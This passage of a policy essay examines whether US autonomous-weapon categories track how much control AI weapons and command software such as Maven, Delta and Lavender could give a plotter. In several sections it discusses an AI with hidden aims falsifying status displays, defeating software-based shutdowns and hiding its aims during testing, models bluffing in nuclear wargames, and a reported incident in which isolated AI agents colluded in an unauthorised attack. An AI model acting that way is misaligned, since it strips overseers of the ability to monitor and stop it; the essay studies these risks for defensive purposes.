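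US rules do account for the possibility that someone will try to make a weapon fail. The Department of Defense requires AI in weapons to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Scharre lists hacking and false data among the ways an enemy could cause an accident, and contrasts armed forces with nuclear power plants, where everyone involved wants the plant to run safely. In both cases, as with the rule against tampering, the adversary is outside the weapon, whereas an AI with its own aim would already be inside the software that operators rely on to control it.

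Several of the directive's safeguards would then give less protection than they appear to. The Department of Defense requires interfaces to provide "transparent feedback on system status", but an AI that controlled the display could falsely show that everything was normal. Operators must have a procedure for deactivating functions. It would still work if it physically cut the power, but might not if it sent a request to the AI's own program. Limits on time and area would hold if the drone had little fuel, but might not if software alone enforced them. The directive also calls for tests of new or revised "operating states" after initial operational testing. Those tests could catch a dangerous change that engineers made by mistake, but would be less likely to reveal an aim that was in the model from the start.

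Safeguards are stronger if they work without the program's cooperation. Scharre describes a related weakness in remote supervision. Distant operators rely on software for control, so a single failure, such as a hack, could both start the attacks and disable the override. Engineers can multiply the chances of the weapon and the override failing only if the two failures are independent, and a hostile AI might cause both.

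The reply is right that testing and monitoring can help. An AI that had to behave well through years of both would have few chances to prepare, so even imperfect checks could delay or expose it. But the reply is too optimistic about other safeguards. The most dependable checks are physical, such as a crew's access to its ship's gun, and the operator of a distant swarm has no such access. The gun and the swarm could both be in the operator-supervised category, so the category doesn't show which has the stronger safeguard.

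### Judging a safety policy by another purpose

A defender can also object that Directive 3000.09 is a weapons-safety policy and shouldn't be faulted for failing to prevent coups, which was never its purpose. An article from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, likewise describes military review in terms of safety. It covers the joint weapons reviews that provide safety assurance for any weapon, whether crewed, autonomous or semi-autonomous, and emphasises averting risk and designing for reliability.

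This objection is a good defence of the directive's drafters, but accepting it means accepting that they did not design the categories to measure leverage, which is the argument against relying on them. This matters because officials and journalists often cite a human in the loop as a general reassurance about military AI. Having a human in the loop is reassuring about who chose a target, but not about how many weapons that person controls. The objection may also weaken over time, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the directive's next version the aim of ensuring that AI respects the chain of command.

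The number of weapons matters for safety too. The directive's stated aim is to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, and the consequences grow with the number of weapons that fail together. Scharre, who writes only about safety and not law or ethics, concludes that militaries must consider every weapon of a type that could fail at once. In the second illustration, the difference between one mistaken engagement and 500 would matter even if nobody wanted to seize power. Safety alone is therefore a reason to count how many weapons share a decision-maker or a model, and to measure how quickly someone can stop them. Two other questions, who can change the target list and how many people must cooperate, have more to do with deliberate misuse. For those, the two-person rules for nuclear weapons are a closer model than the directive.

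## Experiments on human approval and supervision

A person who selects targets protects against a false one only if they refuse it, and a person who supervises a weapon protects against a malfunction only if they notice it in time. The categories depend on whether people have these roles, not on how well they perform them. Experiments can measure that performance. The best evidence so far is on approval and comes from two studies that used the same task. There is less evidence on how one person supervises many machines, and studies of AI advice to national leaders have mostly left out human decision-makers.

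### Rejecting a wrong identification

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to rely on one too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested for both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

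Participants used a few visible features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, a supposed teammate offered its identification after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate's advice was right, and whether they described the teammate as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

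Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. This fits the theory that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgment. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so this study is better evidence of who listens to an AI than of how often a competent operator would approve a bad strike.

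*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent correct and the comparison group 52 percent. The main test used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

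Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include many trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3).

A cadet's approval would not necessarily stop the other 92 percent of the AI's mistakes, because some cadets had probably made the same mistake before the AI gave its advice and so had nothing to change. The paper describes limiting the analysis to trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the sample size suggests that the analysis included other trials too. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the expected number of trials with AI advice of any kind is about 524, close to the 516 that the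 paper reports.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the AI misidentifies 100 aircraft, and that cadets judging unaided are wrong 23 percent of the time, as they were in practice. They would agree with 23 of the AI's errors from the start and switch to the AI's answer in about eight more cases, so they would accept about 31 of the 100 errors. Members of the public would accept about 66. Approval by trained people is a real check on a single strike, but even in an easy task it could let through almost a third of the errors.

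The sample size also casts doubt on the paper's figures for algorithm aversion (44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public). They may include people who answered correctly, heard the AI agree, and so had no reason to change their answer.

The cadets switched more readily when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a military whose tests reliably predicted how a system would behave. But an AI that hid its aims during testing would benefit from the same trust.

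A long record of good advice could make people even less careful. An earlier review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so operators who had seen their software be right for months might approve its first false target more readily than the cadets did.

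Refusal may be harder in a command post than it was in this task. Participants answered before they heard the advice, whereas an operator whose software proposes targets sees the proposal first. Participants could also see the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice, so the researchers excluded those rounds from the cadet analysis. An operator who knows a target only as a symbol on a shared display is in much the same position as participants in those rounds, and the weapon's category doesn't show whether its operator could check the target.

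The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. These errors matter most for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators have to step in when the weapon goes wrong and may get no prompt to do so. The results therefore apply mainly to semi-autonomous weapons.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They acknowledge that the cadets were students, that fewer than half of those invited took part, and that the comparison group had answered three years earlier and included far more women. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study can't prove it. The researchers also warn that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a danger that tests of individuals would miss. A commander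 who wanted bad targets approved could issue such a procedure, and the best-trained operators might be the most likely to follow it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator in the aircraft task judged one object at a time, but aggregate leverage depends on whether one person can direct many machines at once. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held six field exercises at army sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders at the last exercise, in November 2021, and concluded that a single human can supervise such a swarm.

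The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town and the vehicles. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, such as surveying the buildings, locating an important target and then securing it. The commander decided when to start each phase and could add orders during the mission, such as surveying a particular building. The commander could choose the vehicles for a task or let a dispatcher program choose suitable ones nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In an Oregon State University news release, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

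On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander handled in the same way. The largest swarm had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, but two commanders ran it. The evidence on single commanders is therefore strongest for swarms with somewhat fewer than 100 real vehicles.

The researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them, to find out whether the job was too much for one person. An algorithm used these recordings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders still completed their missions.

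The researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so the estimate has no measurements of visual workload. This is a large gap because the commanders did their job mostly by looking. The researchers instead used an average value from a model of a different supervisory task, which can't show when a commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing. Since 2017, both commanders had been on the team that built the system, and they practised with it every week, so an ordinary soldier would probably find the work harder.

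No one had to make a difficult judgment about a target either. Coded tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies, bombs and bystanders. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up its meaning and triggered any response needed. "Neutralising" an enemy meant sending a Bluetooth signal. Telling a fighter from a resident in a real town would be much harder than reading a tag, and the exercise did not test whether one person could supervise a hundred machines doing that.

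This somewhat supports the defenders of the categories. The commander could manage so many vehicles partly because the software made most of the small decisions, including how to respond to each tag. An armed swarm that responded to enemies this way would be autonomous. If the commander had to select the targets instead, the time needed might limit how many weapons one person could use, at least against scattered targets in a city. Nobody in the OFFSET trial measured how much this would reduce aggregate leverage.

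The trial is weaker evidence about stopping a swarm. The commander could order vehicles to stop or return, and could end a task from a side panel. But the study measured how well commanders carried out missions. The researchers did not secretly introduce a fault and time how long the commander took to notice it. The commander worked in a closed room, could hear the drones take off but not see them, and relied on the vehicles' own reports for their positions. If the display had been false, someone outside would have had to tell the commander. Vehicles sometimes lost contact when buildings blocked the signal.

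Many team members worked outside, where they acted as safety spotters, set up the dispatcher and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles behind another OFFSET team's swarm. The commander followed the situation but did not direct the vehicles. A separate operator turned the mission plan into orders, and an engineer monitored the network and the health of each machine.

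Plotters with a swarm like these would need help from more than one person, or would have to hide the mission from the rest of the team. A crew that stopped changing batteries could end the operation within half an hour. But none of these people approved targets, and many knew little about what the swarm was doing elsewhere. Better batteries and automatic charging would remove much of their influence without changing the weapon's category.

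### Language models in simulated wars

AI may also advise the people who decide whether to fight at all. Researchers have tested this mainly by having language models play wargames. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues put five models in the role of national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common.

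In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with newer models, which have since been replaced. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with no human players. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

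Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing.

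These results measure escalation between states, not the seizing of power. Each model began with full authority over its country's forces. It had no superior to obey or deceive, and no option to take control from the people who lawfully held it. An AI could be far too aggressive towards foreign rivals and still do whatever its own government ordered. It could also keep the peace with rivals while disobeying its government. In *AI 2027*, the two countries' AI systems hide their bargain behind a peace agreement, so a test like Payne's might rate them as safe.

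Other studies have broadened the subject but have not addressed that question. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the 2024 method to legal and moral harm, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models' choices with those of people in multi-round crisis exercises.

Two of Payne's findings bear on how far operators should trust an AI that has behaved well. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time. Once a crisis approached nuclear use, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and its opponents could not adapt. An AI that wanted to mislead its operators might also build trust first. But Claude was bluffing an enemy in a game that allowed bluffing. That is very different from deceiving the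 people it works for, which the simulation did not test.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Officers who had tried it only in open-ended exercises would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain part of the change. Testing itself may also affect what a model does, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. If so, good behaviour in an exercise is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a war.

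The wargames also don't show whether commanders would take a model's advice. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared the choices of language models and national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. It doesn't show what an expert would do with a model's recommendation. The aircraft experiments do measure whether people accept advice, but on a task that takes seconds and has a right answer, whereas a commander has no guide for checking a recommendation to move an army.

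### Testing operators against a system that deceives them

None of these studies tested operators against a command system that deliberately misled all of them. In the aircraft task, the researchers gave wrong advice at random, so one participant's false identification was unrelated to another's. A system that deliberately misled operators could show them all the same false target, and the cadets' error rate does not predict how many would then make the same mistake together.

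People may also be better at resisting deception than the laboratory results suggest. Participants worked alone and could not ask a colleague or telephone the unit they were about to attack. In a real headquarters, one suspicious analyst might alert everyone else. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams to study the effect of military procedures, and a similar design could test resistance to deception.

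An experiment could give several trained crews semi-autonomous weapons with software that is accurate for days and then labels a friendly headquarters as an enemy one on every screen at once. Some crews would have only the shared display, and others would also have a sensor or telephone line that the software did not control. The researchers would count how many crews approved the strike and measure how long the first crew to refuse took to warn the others and get the system shut down. The difference between the two groups would show how much an independent source of information adds to human approval as a safeguard.

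## What fielded systems and recorded incidents show

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of US Army Patriot air-defence systems classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, and later showed a missile that did not exist. Patriot batteries fired both times, killing three coalition airmen. This is the best-documented case of people failing to stop a weapon they were supervising. The evidence on command software is more recent and much more limited.

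### Patriot crews and the aircraft they shot down

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar Army systems for more than 35 years, describes the battery's two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

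Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003, but under its present definitions, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode would be semi-autonomous, and one in automatic mode would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A crew could therefore change the weapon from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised autonomous operation by flipping a switch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, also lists Patriot among the older systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

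In the first shootdown, the Patriot software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules let crews fire at such missiles in self-defence. Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

That check failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare for a possible engagement. The battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18.

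The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. His job was to control the engagement, but he started it with an order he thought was a precaution. An Army board later decided that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, but on either view a person could have intervened and didn't.

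The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and that the operating procedure was largely automatic. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The crews engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged that eight of the attempts succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, which is a tiny fraction of the sorties but 18 percent of the 11 targets it engaged. A supervisor who sees almost no errors over a month of flights may have little practice at catching one when the system is about to fire.

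Hawley argues that people in general are bad at this kind of supervision. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also writes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. For about 20 years, a rule had required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this often meant little more than having someone sit at the console. He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in an explanation that proves him right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the training and the software, and recommended giving operators more control.

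The board also blamed the lack of shared data. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were too weak for them to compare what each had detected, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Data from another radar might have shown those who shot down the F-18 that no missile was there, though the board did not draw that conclusion. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

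More sharing would have made the batteries safer, but it would also have increased network-level leverage, because a false track in a shared picture could mislead every battery that relied on it instead of just one. The board welcomed plans for a successor system with much closer links to other air-defence systems. Whether such links make a force easier to capture depends on whether the sensors check one another or all feed a single program that nobody checks.

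Like the Phalanx gun, each Patriot battery defends one place, so it gives a plotter little overall leverage. But the Air Force had operational control of all the Patriot units, and after the F-18's loss it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for that, so the decision in practice took Patriot out of the war. The order revoked authority quickly and effectively, and it worked because human crews obeyed it. In a coup, a plotter in the same post could use this power, which the batteries' category doesn't reflect, to stop loyal air defences from firing.

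### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is command software, so its users, unlike the Patriot crews, may be far from any weapon. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Google was the original contractor and let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested. The US software company Palantir later became the main contractor. The system now combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence on enemy troops, and in a Pentagon demonstration it turned an observed threat into a set of strike options for a commander.

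Maven's reach has grown quickly. Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026, Maven had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget and plans. CSIS describes it as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons.

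That decision changed how the Pentagon pays for Maven but did not give it a category under Directive 3000.09. The weapons that hit the targets Maven suggests can all be semi-autonomous, as long as people choose each target.

The largest known use of Maven is in the US and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Several reported figures measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Who reports it |
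|---|---|---|
| Strike options prepared before the war's first strikes | More than 1,000 | NDTV |
| Targets that the US and Israel hit in the first 24 hours | Roughly 1,000 | The Zambian Observer, relaying the Washington Post |
| US targets a day once the campaign had settled, after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Newsmax, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| US and Israeli strikes by early April | More than 11,000 | International Business Times |

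None of these figures shows how many targets Maven found or how many of its suggestions people rejected. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* notes that US Central Command has not detailed the software's role, though Palantir's executives have called the war the first major conflict in which AI was central. They have a commercial interest in that claim. The company also insists that commanders make the final decisions.

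At 500 targets a day, the whole force would approve a target about every three minutes. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers were approving targets at once and staff could have prepared some of them long before. NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran* reports that Maven cuts the time needed to identify a target from several hours to under a minute. That may give people more time to check each target, or commanders may use the time saved to strike more targets. We can't tell from the published figures which happened in Iran.

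The number of people who had to cooperate matters more for a takeover. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”*, a second-hand summary of the Washington Post's reporting, repeats a claim that Maven let a team of 20 in one Army corps do analytical work that would otherwise take 2,000 people. If that is roughly right, most of the analysts who might once have noticed a strange target no longer see it. The same article describes Maven as recommending weapons and assessing the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees the option. In the older process that Ekelhof studied, analysts, lawyers and weapons planners were separate people. A lawyer who starts from Maven's legal assessment is a weaker check on Maven, even if the lawyer still signs off.

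These are claims about efficiency, relayed by an outlet that did none of the original reporting, so they are leads more than findings. They do identify the number most worth knowing about Maven, which is how many people look at the underlying evidence for a target before someone approves it.

The war also showed how dependent command software can become on one supplier. Newsmax reports that Anthropic's model Claude gave Maven the ability to answer questions in ordinary language. After breaking with the company, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran campaign while it looked for a replacement. Nobody has reported that Anthropic tried to interfere with the system. Still, many strikes may have depended for a time on a component that the military could not drop mid-war.

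Maven is still far from being a single program that runs the whole US force. Bondar and Mande write in the CSIS paper that it was built for intelligence and targeting, and does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of one another's way or direct thousands of drones in real time. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army are each building their own networks, and drone makers sell separate control software for their own products. Bondar and Mande consider this fragmentation a military weakness. It would also be an obstacle to someone trying to seize power, because capturing Maven would not give them control of the rest. The Pentagon has good military reasons to end the fragmentation and is spending money to do so, which would also remove that obstacle.

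There is also little evidence about Maven's accuracy. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the technology's use in US operations in Somalia. He found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, and the headline finding is that civilian harm rose when the US introduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, since the pace and aims of the campaign may also have changed. The investigation also concerns an early version, used years before the Iran war.

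The Pentagon is investigating a strike during the Iran war that hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg mentions the investigation in its article on the new targeting doctrine but does not attribute the strike to AI. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more software might prevent such errors, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would also make it harder to add a false target to the list unnoticed, as long as whoever controlled the list did not control the check.

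### Delta, a network without a single commander

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in connecting drones, and its system, Delta, distributes control differently. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, and units asked for more functions as the war went on. According to CSIS, it now keeps drones from getting in one another's way, helps tell friend from foe, streams live video with AI analysis and carries secure messages. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that it joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network.

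Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to Ukraine's forces, but under its definitions most of their drones would be semi-autonomous, or perhaps manually guided munitions, which the directive does not cover. Delta would probably have no category, as long as people kept selecting the targets.

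Delta's network-level leverage is high. An intruder could mislead thousands of Ukrainian crews, and one who could change which units appeared as friendly might get them to attack their own side or hold fire when they should not. Delta's aggregate leverage is much lower, because an intruder could not simply order the drones to fly. Each small attack drone still needs a crew of several people, and Delta's developers meant it more to inform those crews than to let a general direct them.

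Delta also draws on sources including commercial satellites, microphones that listen for drones, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Crews can detect false information in one source by comparing it with the others, but only if they can see the separate sources and not just the finished map.

Russia is building a counterpart to Delta called Svod. It also has the V2U, the drone closest to the strictest US category. Bondar and Mande call the V2U fully autonomous, but they also write that nobody has yet fielded a single platform that is truly autonomous from start to finish. If the V2U does choose its own targets, it would fall in a stricter category than anything a typical Ukrainian crew flies. But a single V2U would give its controller far less leverage than access to Delta, which has no category. This is the same mismatch as between the ship's gun and the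 theatre-wide target list, and here the two systems, the V2U and Delta, are both in service.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The most detailed public claims about how little human approval can involve come from Israel. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point early in the war.

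The officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They did this even though an internal check of a sample had found that the program was wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. Approving the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person roughly 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, though the military did not strike everyone on the list and many officers shared the work. An approval requirement may therefore demand very little human labour if nobody sets a minimum standard for it.

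Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law. The denial fits poorly with a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, reported by the Guardian. In it, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described using data science to find unknown members of a group from the known ones. The lecture does not establish how officers approved strikes after October 2023, and the public evidence on that still consists mainly of anonymous testimony and an official denial.

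If the officers were right, every bomb could still have counted as semi-autonomous under the US definitions, since a person selected each target before the weapon flew. The definitions set no minimum time for that selection and do not specify what the person must review. One officer told Abraham that the number of people on the list depended on where the military set the threshold for counting someone as an operative. Whoever set that threshold could add thousands of targets with one decision, without persuading any approver to act differently, yet the US categories do not cover the program that applied it.

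Later disclosures concern the data behind Israeli targeting more than Lavender itself. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used it to help prepare air strikes. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and in September cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

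A private company thus withdrew a service from a military intelligence unit because of how the unit used it. The vendor clause in NSPM-11 is meant to prevent this kind of outside intervention at US agencies. The check was weak in this case, because the company acted only after journalists exposed the practice, and the customer had time to leave. No independent audit of Lavender appears to be public.

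### What Pentagon officials know about their own projects

In its October review, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office asked people who build military AI what they know about its risks, which outsiders seldom get to do. The review gives the Defense Department's own count of 378 AI uses as of February. The ten that auditors examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

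KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. That number is hard to interpret because a team that found risks at least looked for them, while the other four may have had a safe project, an early one, or no serious search. It is more troubling that three officials did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, because people must notice that a system has gone wrong before they can revoke its authority.

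The review does not report which projects belong to weapons covered by Directive 3000.09, so it can't show whether projects in stricter categories get better monitoring. The auditors selected the ten projects, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council that is supposed to resolve problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address a staff shortage. But its January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

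Pentagon funding requests follow the same trend. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's central office for drone autonomy, began only in late 2025, according to CSIS. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon has requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times its first budget. Congress has not approved the request and may not. A tenth of that money would buy about 108,000 attack drones, assuming $50,000 each, though the Pentagon might spend it on software, ships or a few expensive aircraft instead. A force of 108,000 drones could not have a separate crew for each one, so a much smaller number of people would have to control most of them, and the budget request doesn't determine how many.

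### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

Unlike the cases above, in which people misused software or trusted it too much, an incident in July 2026 involved AI systems that acted together without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that pursue a task by themselves, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

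The attack ran from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. An armed fleet that acted for nine days before its owner understood what was happening could decide the outcome of a coup. The incident also undermines an assumption behind several safeguards, that many copies of a system will act separately if nobody connects them.

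The incident is still weak evidence about weapons. The agents had no weapons and no place in a chain of command, and nothing suggests that they sought power over anyone. They were already in a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was much closer to their assigned task than a mutiny would be to a drone's. A military network may be better or worse isolated than a company's test environment, and the incident gives no evidence either way. It shows that a large group of AI agents can cooperate in something their owner did not authorise, but how likely that is in a system built to direct weapons remains unknown.

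### Gaps in the record

Nobody has observed an attempt, by people or by an AI, to seize a country with AI-controlled weapons or command software. The claim that Maven, Delta and Lavender would give a plotter leverage is therefore an inference from how many people and weapons depend on them. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that a plotter could get in, stay hidden and make the units obey. The lack of attempts is also poor evidence that these systems are safe, because Maven has had more than 100,000 users for only a very short time and attempted coups are rare in the countries that have such software.

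Secrecy affects nearly every case. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot findings and classified the full report. The Pentagon has not released figures on how often commanders reject Maven's suggestions, and Israel disputes the basic description of Lavender. Armed forces also have more reason to investigate a shot-down aircraft than a bad target that an analyst removed from a list. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failures of human supervision, which makes people look like a weaker safeguard than they may be.

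These cases don't test the strictest category, unsupervised autonomous weapons. Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised weapon, and the weapons that Maven and Lavender served were mostly semi-autonomous. There is no well-documented US case of a large force of unsupervised autonomous weapons. If such a force gave its controller more leverage than Maven does, the categories would appear to track control better than they do on present evidence, at least at the strict end, but they would still leave out command software.

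Armed forces already hold records that could reduce these doubts. Maven's logs could show what share of proposed targets people rejected, how long they spent on each one, and how many opened the underlying images. Access records could show how many accounts can change a target list or a threshold without a second person's agreement. Auditors with clearances could examine both sets of records and publish the totals without naming any targets.

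## Proposals to redraw the categories

If auditors found from Maven's access records that either of two people could change a theatre's target list alone, Directive 3000.09 would probably not require the Pentagon to do anything about it. The order to revise the directive has prompted several writers to propose improvements. Most want safer or faster military AI, and only a few are concerned with coups.

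A rule based on leverage would leave a ship's defence gun alone and become stricter as an armed swarm grew. It would be at least as strict about theatre-wide targeting software as about the swarm, even if a person approved every strike. The proposals handle some of these cases better than others.

### Counting command software as a weapon

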